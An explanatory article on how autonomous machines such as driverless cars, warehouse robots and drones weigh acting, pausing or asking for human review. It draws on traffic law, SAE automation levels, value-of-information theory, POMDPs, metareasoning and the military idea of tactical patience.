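# Pausing or asking for human review: defaults for autonomous machines when action is permitted but not urgent

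## What does it mean for a machine to pause when it may act?

Driverless cars, warehouse robots, drones and the controllers of chemical plants make most of their decisions without a person. Often the rules allow such a machine to act but nothing requires it to act immediately. It can then act, hold its present state while it gathers information, or refer the decision to a person. Its default is what it does when nothing in the situation points to a better choice. Engineers have to set this default in advance, and because the same software may run on thousands of machines, a small misjudgement about when to wait can recur across all of them.

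Suppose a driverless car reaches a junction in California where the traffic lights are dead. Under the state's Vehicle Code, which Humboldt County reproduces, a human driver "shall stop at the intersection, and may proceed with caution" once it is safe. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles likewise tells learners, in its *California Driver's Handbook*, to stop as if there were stop signs in all directions and then go on carefully.

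A driverless car has stopped at a junction where the traffic lights are out. A parked lorry hides part of the road to its left, two cars stand on the cross street, and a queue is forming behind. The car could treat the junction as an all-way stop and take its turn, wait until the view clears, or ask a person in a control room to look at its camera pictures. The robotaxi company Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but occasionally request a "confirmation check". During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, a backlog of these requests delayed some of the answers.

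### Permitted, required, urgent, reversible

The Vehicle Code uses "shall" for what is required and "may" for what is only permitted, two things people easily confuse. A driver shall stop at a dead traffic signal, and one who rolls through breaks the law. After stopping, the driver may go on but doesn't have to do so immediately. Waving another car through first, or taking ten seconds for a better look, breaks no rule about dead signals.

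Neither verb settles how soon the driver should go. That depends on urgency, meaning how much is lost with each further second of waiting. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of regulations adopted in April 2026, defines an emergency, the most urgent case, as a sudden, unexpected occurrence "demanding immediate action" to prevent or limit damage to life, health, property or essential public services. Most delays are far less serious. The people queuing behind the car at the dead lights lose a little time every second, but nobody gets hurt. An action is "permitted but not urgent" when the rules allow it and putting it off for a while causes little harm. A longer delay could cause more harm, because the queue keeps growing.

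Permission and urgency are separate properties of an action. If a delivery robot has to return to its charger before the end of its shift, the trip is permitted, and even required, but at noon it isn't urgent. A car about to be hit from behind by a lorry might be able to escape only by mounting the pavement, which is extremely urgent but against the rules.

Permission also depends on facts that the machine has to perceive correctly. The Louisiana Legislature's *Vehicle approaching intersection in which traffic lights are inoperative* treats a junction as an all-way stop when the lamps are completely dark. A flashing yellow lamp counts as a caution sign, a flashing red one counts as a stop sign, and a police officer's directions override all of these rules. A camera image taken between two flashes shows a dark lamp, so the car can be unable to determine from that image which rule applies.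 A very short wait resolves this, since a flashing lamp will presumably light up again in a second or so.

The last property is reversibility, meaning whether the machine or somebody else can undo the action, and with what consequences. Reversibility is a matter of degree. A car that edges half a metre past the line can stop again. If it brakes halfway across the junction, it stands in the path of the cross traffic and can't back out, because the queue has closed up behind it.

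The choice of default depends mostly on these properties together. For the car at the dead traffic lights, going is permitted, mildly urgent and hard to reverse, while edging forward is easy to reverse and lets the car see more of the hidden road. A sensible default is to edge forward, look, and go when there is a clear gap. If the situation is still unclear after that, it makes sense to ask a person. If the lorry drives off, the car has little reason to wait.

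Suppose a warehouse robot that sorts returned goods picks up a parcel with a smudged label, and its software identifies shelf 14 as the most likely destination. The robot is allowed to put the parcel there, nobody is waiting for it, and a worker can move it if the guess is wrong. The robot should probably go ahead and log its doubt. Now suppose the most likely destination is the shredder. Permission and urgency are unchanged, and setting the parcel aside until a person has looked at the label does almost no harm. The default changes from acting to asking only because a shredded parcel can't be restored.

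Urgency can outweigh an action's irreversibility as a reason to pause. Suppose a chemical reactor holds a batch that gives off heat as it reacts, and its controller can inject an inhibitor, a substance that stops the reaction and ruins the batch. While the temperature is slightly above target and the cooling works, the controller has good reason to hold off and call an operator, because the injection can't be undone and the cooling may well catch up. If the cooling pump fails and the temperature climbs faster every minute, the plant's safety rules will require the injection they previously only permitted, whether or not the operator answers. The injection is still irreversible, but delay now is too, because nobody can undo a burst vessel. A designer who checks only whether the action can be undone, and not whether the delay can, will build a controller that waits too long.

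### A pause has effects of its own

A pause here means holding the present state while gathering information or waiting for an answer. The machine's own commands stay the same, but conditions keep changing, so pausing is not a neutral option. A hovering drone drains its battery, and a stopped car blocks a lane. If a controller holds a valve shut while the reaction behind it makes gas, the pressure rises.

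Traffic rules sometimes forbid the pause. According to the California DMV, drivers must not stop in a roundabout, and the law bars them from stopping in an intersection where they lack the space to get across. The handbook also warns against stopping in the middle of a crosswalk, because a blind pedestrian may have to walk around the car into moving traffic. A car at the line before traffic lights that have failed may either go or wait, but two metres further on, it is no longer clearly permitted to wait.

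Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to stop in uncertain situations. Stopping does little harm on a quiet street, but it is harder to defend where it puts people in danger or where many cars stop at once.

A pause can also use up the options it was meant to keep open. Suppose a drone is hovering while it waits for clearance to land at a customer's house. It has enough charge for twelve more minutes in the air and needs seven to fly home. The point of no return, the last moment at which a protective action still prevents the harm, is therefore five minutes away, although the drone could stay in the air for another seven after that. The time left before the point of no return is the slack, and any waiting or asking must fit within it. An operator who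 replies after six minutes is too late, because the drone is still flying but no longer has enough charge to get home.

### Asking a person

Human review means that a person confirms, corrects or refuses a decision before the machine carries it out. Waymo's confirmation check appears to be one example, and German law on automated cars contains another. Kröger and Brettin (2026) explain in *Automated vehicles* that when a car has stopped because it could not go on, it proposes a manoeuvre for rejoining the traffic. A remote technical supervisor then has to check the proposal and accept it, or pick one of several variants the car has worked out.

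The California DMV regulations distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice, and can revise its goals or tasks, while the vehicle continues to drive itself. A remote driver performs part or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking and accelerating. Remote assistance may amount to review, as when the assistant answers "yes, go", or it may only add a fact, such as that the street ahead is closed. Remote driving is not review, because the person makes the decisions.

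Remote assistance and remote driving differ most clearly when the radio link drops. A car under remote assistance can still drive itself without its human adviser, but a remotely driven car has lost its driver, so something on board has to take over within moments.

### When the system cannot continue

A fallback is what the system does when a pause brings no answer or a fault leaves the machine unable to continue. For road vehicles, the fallback is usually meant to reach a minimal risk condition, which the California DMV defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car in this condition looks the same to a bystander as one that is pausing, but the pausing car could still drive off by itself.

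Who has to carry out the fallback depends on the level of automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). The relevant levels here are 3 and 4, at which the system does all the driving while it is switched on and within the conditions it was designed for. At Level 3, a person in the car has to be ready to step in. The role table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* lists that person's duties as responding in good time to a request to intervene, noticing relevant failures in the vehicle, and deciding whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition. An inattentive driver gets some time to prepare for the handover, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels*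 (2021). At Level 4, the system must cope without a driver while it stays within its intended conditions.

A car that can do all the driving may still need a person to bring it to a stop. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains that driving and falling back are distinct functions, and the ability to do one does not guarantee the ability to do the other. A car that has just lost a sensor, for example, has to stop using only the equipment that still works. In practice, the boundary between cars that need a person for fallback and cars that don't is not strict. The trade magazine Assembly reported that the 2021 revision of the SAE definitions allows for some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to the people inside at Level 4.

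The levels matter to the choice between acting, waiting and asking because they change what happens when no one answers. A Level 3 car that requests a takeover may be depending on the person to get it out of trouble, so a lack of response is dangerous. A Level 4 car that consults a remote assistant is requesting help to continue its trip, and if no answer comes it must still be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Review can therefore be slow or patchy at Level 4 without the car losing control, though the delay may hold up traffic behind it.

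Kröger and Brettin point out that "minimal risk" refers to the least risky state available in the current situation, which may not be safe. In fog, the hard shoulder of a motorway may be the best place a faulty car can reach and still be dangerous. Industrial engineers speak of a safe state, the condition in which a plant or machine can do least harm. For a saw, that means stopping the blade, but a reactor must keep its cooling running. Some vehicle researchers use "safe state" more strictly. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) takes up a definition by Stolte and colleagues, in which a safe state poses no unreasonable risk. They add that a minimal risk condition may not meet this standard.

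Regulators face the same gap. The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July of a new regulation on automated driving, which uses the term "mitigated risk condition", arguably the more accurate of the two. While the regulation was still in draft, SAE observed in *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) that it did not define an unsafe stopping place and would not require manufacturers to report a car that reached this condition in one. On that reading, a car that stops in an unsafe place still complies with the regulation.

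Under EU rules, Kröger and Brettin write, a fully automated vehicle may leave this stopped condition only after its own self-checks, a human operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. An international standard from 2024 calls for human involvement every time. A car that stopped because nobody answered may therefore need someone to answer before it can move again. Kröger and Brettin's list of nearly 30 reasons for such stops includes a lost radio connection, and a car that stops for that reason cannot consult anyone remotely until the link returns.

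### What the evidence has to settle

Whether a machine should wait or ask depends on three facts that definitions cannot establish: whether waiting brings useful information, whether the reviewer improves the decision, and whether there is time.

At the junction where the traffic lights are out, whether waiting would improve the car's view depends on the lorry blocking it. If the lorry's driver has gone to lunch, the view from behind the line will be no better in a minute, and the car will see more by creeping forward. If the lorry is about to pull out, the car can wait a few seconds for a clear view and lose almost nothing.

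The remote reviewer sees the road largely through the car's own cameras, so they can improve the car's decision only by adding something the software lacks. They may recognise that the man waving in the road is a police officer, or know that the whole district has lost power. A reviewer who approves whatever the car proposes only adds delay, and one who misreads a grainy picture can turn a good decision into a bad one.

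The car can probably wait behind the line for half a minute. Once it is in the junction with a van coming towards it from the left, it may have only a second or two, which is too little time for a person in a control room to understand the scene and reply.

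## When is waiting for information worth more than acting now?

An autonomous car waiting at a junction for a better view benefits only if what it sees could change what it does. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have had a way to calculate the value of such information, which a designer can compare with the losses from waiting.

### What an observation is worth

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, worked out how to value information by its consequences in a 1966 paper (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). The value of an observation is the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it, before subtracting the cost of the observation. Claude Shannon's earlier measure of information depends only on how probable an event is. Howard observed that if losing all your assets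 in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense.

Howard's worked example is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the job lies between 0 and 1, the lowest rival bid lies between 0 and 2, and all values in each range are equally likely. Its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of about 0.28. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who sells perfect answers. Learning its own cost in advance would raise the company's expected profit by only about 0.01, while learning the rival's bid would double it. Knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although its range is only twice as wide, because it lets the company control whether it wins.

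The same goes for a car at a junction. It may be completely uncertain about what a parked lorry is carrying and almost certain that no cyclist is hidden behind it, but only whether there is a cyclist affects whether the car should go.

Howard also concluded that a real, imperfect measurement can't be worth more than a perfect answer, so if a perfect answer doesn't justify the delay, no sensor reading does. He further concluded that answers can be worth more together than separately. Knowing both figures raises the bidder's profit by slightly more than the sum of the gains from knowing each one alone. A machine that judges each observation on its own can therefore stop looking too soon.

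In symbols, let b(s) be the probability that the machine assigns to each possible situation s, and u(a, s) the worth of taking action a in that situation. The best immediate action is then worth

V(b) = maxₐ Σₛ b(s) u(a, s)

An observation o changes the probabilities from b to bₒ. The value of information of the next observation is the average worth of the best action after it, minus the worth of the best action now:

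VOI = Σₒ P(o) V(bₒ) − V(b)

If the observation takes time t and each unit of delay loses value c, the machine should wait if the value of information (VOI) is greater than c × t and t fits within the slack. Otherwise it should take the best action available. VOI cannot be negative here, since the machine could always ignore the observation, so the only reasons not to wait are the loss from delay and the deadline.

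### Irreversible actions

Suppose a warehouse robot is permitted to shred a pallet of returned stock. If the stock is worthless, shredding it frees shelf space worth 20. If some of it is still good, shredding it loses 10. The two are equally likely, so shredding now is worth (20 − 10) / 2 = 5 on average. A scan would reveal which it is, but the delay would lose 1. After the scan, the robot shreds the pallet only if the stock is worthless, so scanning first is worth 20 / 2 − 1 = 9 on average. Waiting is better, even though shredding straight away has a positive expected value.

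If a collection bin replaces the shredder, a worker can retrieve the pallet after a wrong decision, leaving a net loss of 2. Acting at once is then worth (20 − 2) / 2 = 9, the same as waiting, so the scan no longer has an advantage. If the net loss were any smaller, acting first would be the better default. In general, waiting for a sure answer is better than acting when the loss from waiting is less than the probability of a bad result times the loss that remains after undoing it. That product is 5 for the shredder and 1 for the bin.

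Economists reached this argument by studying decisions about land and wildlife. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by criticizing studies of pollution damage for treating probabilities as certainties. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the argument as a choice over two periods. A developer can build on land now or later but cannot undo it, and learns between the two periods whether the development will do good or harm. An analyst who uses only today's averages will underestimate the advantage of leaving the land alone. The "quasi-option value" corrects for this. When the average is positive, it equals the probability of harm times the size of the harm. For the shredding robot, that is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is the scan's gross benefit.

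Fisher and Hanemann corrected another economist who had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting. In their model, quasi-option value is never negative, but the net benefit can be, because it also subtracts what the developer would have earned in the first period. Arrow and Fisher had never held that irreversible actions are always wrong. If the scan cost 6 instead of 1, the robot should shred the pallet now.

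The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in 1974. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) summarise it as the principle that a rational agent who expects more information before making later choices will take a less irreversible position today. Their laboratory subjects behaved much as Henry predicted, which suggests that the principle is compatible with ordinary judgement. But Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need modifying when a project can go ahead at many levels instead of all or nothing. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the principle holds more widely than economists had recognised, but it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits at one date for benefits at another.

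Waiting is useful only if information arrives during the wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* states that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Sometimes only the action itself can resolve it. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. This strengthens the case for doing something now, and Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the argument for holding back can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings the information. The practical question is then how much action is needed to get the information. For the car at the dead traffic lights, creeping forward may be enough.

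### Noisy observations and the tiger problem

The scan in the warehouse gives a certain answer at the first attempt, which real sensors seldom do. For repeated, unreliable observations, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a model called the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a list of possible states of the world, a list of actions, the probability T that an action turns one state into another, and the reward for each action in each state. The agent, meaning whatever makes the decisions, cannot see the state. It receives only observations, each with a known probability O of occurring in a given state. So it keeps a belief, a probability for every state, and revises this after each action a and observation o:

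b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum predicts how the world has changed since the last step. O then gives more weight to the states in which this observation was likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula treats actions meant to gather information the same way as actions meant to change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that every action does both. For example, a robot that stops to ask the way arrives later, and one that drives on may crash and learn that it was in a dead end.

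In their best-known illustration, the agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. It gains 10 points for opening the door to the reward and loses 100 for opening the door to the tiger. It can also listen, losing 1 point each time, with an 85% chance of hearing the tiger on the correct side.

With no information, opening a door is worth (10 − 100) / 2 = −45 on average. After one report, it is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Reports from opposite sides cancel out, so only one side's lead over the other matters. The table shows the results when the agent plays a single round, with no discount for late rewards, and opens a door as soon as that lead reaches a fixed number of reports.

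| Lead before opening | Chance of the right door | Worth of opening at that point | Average number of reports | Average result after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | −6.5 | 1.0 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

A lead of three is best, but a rule that looks only one observation ahead would stop listening at a lead of one. At that point, a second report either matches the first, and the agent opens the same door as before, or conflicts with it and returns the agent to even odds. Neither outcome gives the agent a reason to switch doors, so the report appears worthless. But after a conflicting report, the agent can keep listening instead of opening a door. With that option, continuing to listen from a lead of one is worth 6.2 after subtracting the penalties for listening, compared with −6.5 for opening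 a door immediately. From a lead of two, the values are 7.8 and 6.7. The correct rule therefore compares acting now with the best plan that begins with an observation, including plans that observe again.

At a lead of three, even certainty would raise the value of opening only from 9.4 to 10. That gain of 0.6 is Howard's ceiling on the value of more information, and listening again subtracts 1, so it's time to stop listening.

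Suppose now that the slack allows at most two reports. If the agent may leave both doors shut without penalty, it should listen twice, open a door if the reports agree and walk away if they conflict, for an average reward of about 3.0. If it has to open a door, it should listen only once, for an average of −7.5. A second report would reduce its reward by 1 and could not help, because the agent would have no time to follow up if the two reports conflicted. The deadline therefore lowers the number of reports the agent should require from three to two if it has a harmless fallback, and to one if it doesn't.

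In the original puzzle, which restarts after each opened door and counts later rewards for less, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the agent should open a door at a lead of two. Averaged over many rounds, an agent that waits for a lead of three earns about 0.98 per step, counting the step in which it opens the door, while one that opens at two earns about 1.08. Repetition favours less listening because time spent listening delays the next round. Similarly, a robot with forty parcels left to sort should check each one less thoroughly than a robot with one parcel and nothing else to do.

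Opening at a fixed lead is an instance of a much older method. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, the statistician Abraham Wald (1945) gave a rule for gathering cases one by one until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator first decides how much risk of each possible mistake to accept, and the two risks can differ. At a junction, going when a van is coming is far worse than staying when the road is clear, so a car should require much stronger evidence to go than to stay. The mathematics is in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). After each observation, the investigator calculates how many times more probable all the data so far would be under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when this ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. With the tiger, each report multiplies or divides the ratio by 0.85 / 0.15,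 about 5.7.

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test. An agent that stops once one answer leads by three needs 4.2 reports on average. An agent that follows the majority of a fixed number of reports needs nine to be as reliable. But the sequential test has no maximum length, which is a problem for a machine with a deadline. About one round in fifty takes more than nine reports, so designers still have to specify what the machine does if time runs out before the test ends.

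With poor sensors, an agent has to wait longer for enough evidence, and waiting can become pointless. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent in the repeating puzzle needs a lead of five before it opens a door. Reaching that lead takes about 15 reports on average, for an expected reward of about 5. In a single round, an agent free to leave would do better not to listen at all.

Designers have applied POMDPs to robot navigation, active sensing and grasping objects (*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, 2012). Exact solutions are hard to find, though. The largest problem that Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman tried in an earlier paper, *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, had 23 states, far fewer than the possible arrangements of traffic at one junction. They also warned against planning as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. A controller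 built that way never acts just to gather information, because its plan assumes that all the information will soon be available anyway. Planning also uses some of the time available before the machine must act, and the value of computation is the gain from further planning minus the loss from that delay.

### When the assumptions fail

The tiger calculation assumes that every report is independent. Suppose instead that in one round out of twenty, an echo makes the tiger sound as if it were behind the other door. A lead of three reports then identifies the right door 94.5% of the time instead of 99.5%, and opening it is worth about 4.0 instead of 9.4. However long the agent listens, that value can't rise above 4.5, because more reports only make the agent surer of where the sound seems to come from. Similarly, thirty frames from a camera with the sun in its lens are closer to one observation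 than to thirty. A machine with this problem gains more from a different kind of observation, such as a radar reading or a view from half a metre further on, than from more frames.

The loss from a delay is easy to understate when it falls on other people. If the robot's pallet blocks an aisle during the scan, and six workers behind it each lose 1, the total loss from waiting is 7. The scan is worth only 5, so the robot should stop waiting, but software that counts only the robot's own loss of 1 will keep scanning.

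Adding up everybody's losses may not be enough either. In a 1980 paper in the same Howard and Matheson collection, Howard argues that nobody may impose a large risk on another person without consent, however efficient it would be. He proposes that society set a limit on the risk of death one person may impose on another, and that a court could forbid anything above it unless the person imposing the risk had insurance to cover the damages. On that view, saving a few seconds for each of a hundred drivers can't justify seriously endangering one pedestrian. The designer would first rule out the options that put bystanders at too much risk, whether the machine moves or stands still, and then weigh information against delay. That order seems sounder for machines in public places, where most of the people at risk never agreed to it.

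Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of the world, which no real machine has. How much this matters depends on the decision. For the robot at the shredder, waiting is the best choice whenever the probability that the stock is worthless lies between 5% and 90%, so a rough estimate is enough. With the retrieval bin, the better choice switches between waiting and acting at exactly 50%, but an error near that point does very little harm. Errors are dangerous when a sensor is overrated and the penalty is severe. If a designer sets the tiger agent to open at a lead of three because its hearing is 85% accurate, but rain has reduced the accuracy to 65%, opening is worth −4.9, although the software computes 9.4.

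A decision-maker who doesn't know the probabilities can ignore them and pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* applies this rule to irreversible choices and gets results similar to the standard ones, but with important quantitative differences. The rule seems too cautious as a machine's everyday default. The worst outcome is −10 for shredding at once, −1 for scanning first and 0 for leaving the pallet alone, so a robot that followed the rule would never scan or shred anything.

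The tiger stays behind its door while the agent listens, and until the agent opens one. If it had a one-in-ten chance of changing places between the last report and the opening of the door, the agent could never be more than 90% sure where it was, and the expected value of opening a door would never exceed −1. Traffic does move while a car waits, so the car has to predict whether the gap will still be there when it reaches the middle of the junction. A long series of past observations helps little with that prediction.

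Waiting can itself change the situation. When a driverless car pauses at dead traffic lights, other drivers may take it as an invitation to go first, closing the gap the car was waiting for. A POMDP can represent such effects in its transition probabilities T, which can differ for waiting and moving off. But to estimate these probabilities, engineers need to know how people respond when the car pauses, which tests of its cameras don't show.

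## How are deliberation and tactical patience modelled?

A driverless car may wait at broken traffic lights to compute, which means working through more possible manoeuvres using the camera images it already has, or to watch what happens next on the road. A faster processor shortens the computing but not the watching, because a cyclist hidden behind a lorry becomes visible only when she rides out.

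### What more computation is worth

Howard's theory of the value of information can also be applied to choosing what to compute. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace this idea to James Matheson in 1968. The best-known version is in Russell and Wefald's *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning means deciding how much to reason, and about what.

In Russell and Wefald's model, the machine always has a current best action α, which it would take if it stopped computing now. A computation S takes some time and may replace α with a different action, α_S. In the notation of Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, the net value of the computation is roughly

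V(S) = E[U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|)

Here U is the value of an action, E is the average over the computation's possible results, and TC is the loss from a delay of length |S|. The machine judges both actions by what it would know after the computation. It gains nothing from a computation that only shows the current plan is worse than it seemed, without finding a better one.

Suppose a warehouse robot is about to drive down aisle A. Another half-second of route search has a one-in-five chance of finding a route that is six seconds shorter. The expected saving is 1.2 seconds, which is more than the search takes, so the robot should search. Once it has checked the likely shortcuts and the chance has fallen to one in twenty, the expected saving is only 0.3 seconds, which is less than the search takes, so the robot should set off. Russell and Wefald's rule is to keep running whichever computation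 has the highest net value, and to act when no computation has a positive net value.

Estimating V(S) itself requires computation. An exact value would have to include every later computation that the first might lead to, so researchers usually treat each computation as if it were the last. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (2013) calls such assumptions "greedy" and "myopic". They cause the same mistake as in the tiger problem, where an agent using a rule that considered only the next report stopped listening too soon.

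### Anytime algorithms and a stopping rule

A machine can stop computing at any moment only if it already has an answer. Schut and Wooldridge mention MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing infections. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify an infection, MYCIN could not reach a decision before then, but a doctor often has to treat the patient based on early signs.

In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) gave the name "anytime algorithms" to methods that have an answer ready whenever they are interrupted and improve it the longer they run. A delivery robot, for example, can start with its stops in any order and keep rearranging them to shorten the route. Other algorithms must be given the deadline in advance, and may have no answer if it is moved earlier.

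Anytime algorithms still need a rule for when to stop. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, proposed one that runs alongside the planner:

1. Start the anytime algorithm.
2. After a fixed interval, about a tenth of a second in their experiments, score the best plan found so far.
3. Add the score to the earlier scores from the same search, fit a curve to them, and extend the curve to predict later scores.
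4. Subtract the cost of the time used from the current score and from each predicted one.
5. If any later moment comes out ahead of acting now, let the algorithm run and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop it and carry out the plan.

Suppose the current plan is worth 16, the curve predicts scores of 16, 22 and 22 for the next three intervals, and each interval of search subtracts 1 from the final value. A rule that looks one interval ahead compares 15 with 16 and stops. Under the full rule, continuing for two intervals is worth 22 − 2 = 20, so the search continues.

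Svegliato and colleagues tested both rules on finding a short tour of 50 to 90 cities. The full rule lost between 1.1% and 1.6% of the attainable utility on average, while the one-interval rule lost between 14% and 37%. Older methods, which often need more than a thousand solved problems beforehand, lost 1.8% to 3.7% with full look-ahead and 34% to 57% without it. Looking further ahead therefore helped much more than changing the prediction method.

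These tests used a known penalty for delay, which the researchers set so that stopping at once and running to the end were both poor choices. A car's penalty for delay is harder to specify because it may be almost zero on an empty street and then jump when a van appears. A fixed deadline is harder still, since the machine needs time to carry out the plan as well as to find it. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) abandons the conventional value-of-computation measure when dividing a robot's planning effort under a deadline.

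### Dividing the time between decisions

Boddy and Dean also considered a machine that faces several decisions but has only one processor. Their method, deliberation scheduling, allocates computing time among the decisions by working backwards from the last one.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot will reach a fork in the corridor in four seconds and a bank of lifts in six. Successive seconds of planning improve the decision at the fork by 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the decision at the lifts by 6, 5, 3 and 1. The robot will have passed the fork by the last two seconds, so it can only spend them on the lifts, which adds 11 points. It gives each of the first four seconds to whichever decision then gains more from it, which adds 8, 4 and 2 at the fork and 3 at the lifts, for a total of 28. A robot that always planned for the nearest decision would gain 15 points at the fork and 11 at the lifts,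 or 26 in total.

Boddy and Dean proved that their schedule is the best possible if each extra second of deliberation helps less than the one before, the machine knows when the decisions are due, and the value of one decision doesn't depend on another. The last condition often fails in practice, because the turn a robot takes at the fork can determine which lifts it reaches.

A machine may also be able to choose where to pause. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) trained a controller that repeatedly chooses between planning for longer and making the next move. In one of their examples, a robot crossing a radioactive site does best to stop and plan where radiation is low, then drive through the worst areas without stopping. Their model treats planning as an action with its own penalty and physical effects. An underwater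 robot, for instance, may drift with the current while it plans.

Budd and colleagues' controller can also postpone planning until the robot knows more. For example, a robot that can't open doors may do better to check whether a door is open before planning routes beyond it. The controller outperformed fixed planning times and earlier adaptive methods on two families of test problems. But it relies on an accurate model of the environment, and Budd and colleagues describe metareasoning without one as largely an open problem.

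### Computing while moving

Many recent robots plan and move at the same time. In February 2025, Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, described a system called Helix that uses two neural networks. The larger network interprets the scene and the instructions seven to nine times a second, and the smaller one uses the larger one's latest output to control the robot's upper body 200 times a second.

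Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced the following month, runs its large model in a data centre and a smaller one on the robot. The developers measured a delay of about 250 milliseconds between a camera image and the resulting movement commands. The commands arrive in batches, so the robot can still follow 50 a second.

The fast part keeps the motion smooth, but the robot is acting on outdated information. In 250 milliseconds, a robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 12 centimetres, and a car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres. If a person reaches into the workspace during that time, only a reflex in the fast part can respond.

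Kevin Black, Manuel Galliker and Sergey Levine tested an alternative to pausing in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025). Their robot kept following its old commands while it computed new ones, and the software fitted the new commands to those already being carried out. An added delay of up to 200 milliseconds hardly affected this robot, whereas one that stood still during each computation became slower as the delay grew. Moving while computing seems the better default when the next few tenths of a second are predictable. A robot beside a person who might move suddenly has more reason to stop first.

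### Tactical patience

People often use the military term "tactical patience" for waiting in order to watch rather than to compute. The US Army manual *Protection of Civilians* (2015) distinguishes situations that require an instant decision from those in which soldiers should hold back and let events develop. It lists questions for commanders and their staffs to consider, including how important the objective is, how great the threat is, what harm waiting could do, and whether time is likely to make things clearer.

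Tactical patience is a maxim with a checklist, not a formal model. The manual gives no probabilities or weights for the answers and no rule for combining them. Some of the questions correspond to quantities in decision theory, such as the value of information (whether time will clarify the situation) and the cost of delay (the harm from waiting). But an engineer who wants a robot to be patient in this sense has to supply all the numbers.

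According to the manual, soldiers can use the time to move to a better vantage point, ask another unit what it sees, or keep enough distance to postpone the decision. For example, someone digging at night could be planting a bomb or could be a farmer avoiding the heat of the day. Waiting in the same spot may not show which it is, but a view from a drone might.

Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds (2023), advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argue that AI systems which speed up military decisions work against tactical patience. They write that extra time lets people see more, understand more and develop more options. Their main example is the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The commander responsible for the region said afterwards that his forces had lacked the time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning who usually comes and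 goes around a target. Nobody can speed up this observation, because it depends on how long people take to go about their day. Older footage would not have helped, since the Taliban takeover had changed how people in the city behaved.

Supporters of these systems answer that faster analysis leaves more time for watching at the end. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies how forces choose targets, because people need time at every stage, and a commander who hasn't worked through a plan will understand it less well. Still, if the point of no return is fixed, an hour saved on sorting images leaves an extra hour before it. The commander decides whether to spend that hour watching, and militaries often buy the software to act sooner than an opponent. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, add that time pressure and opaque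 software can together marginalise human judgement even when a person formally makes the decision.

Jerae Perez, a US Army sergeant writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, makes the opposing argument that hesitation gives the enemy time. Perez describes a leader who has a confirmed target and the authority to act, but loses the opportunity while waiting to see whether any of the superiors watching his video feed will stop him. This is a strong argument against waiting for reassurance, but it doesn't show that tactical patience is a mistake. The leader doesn't expect to learn anything more about the target, so waiting has no value for that decision. In Kabul, further watching might have prevented the strike.

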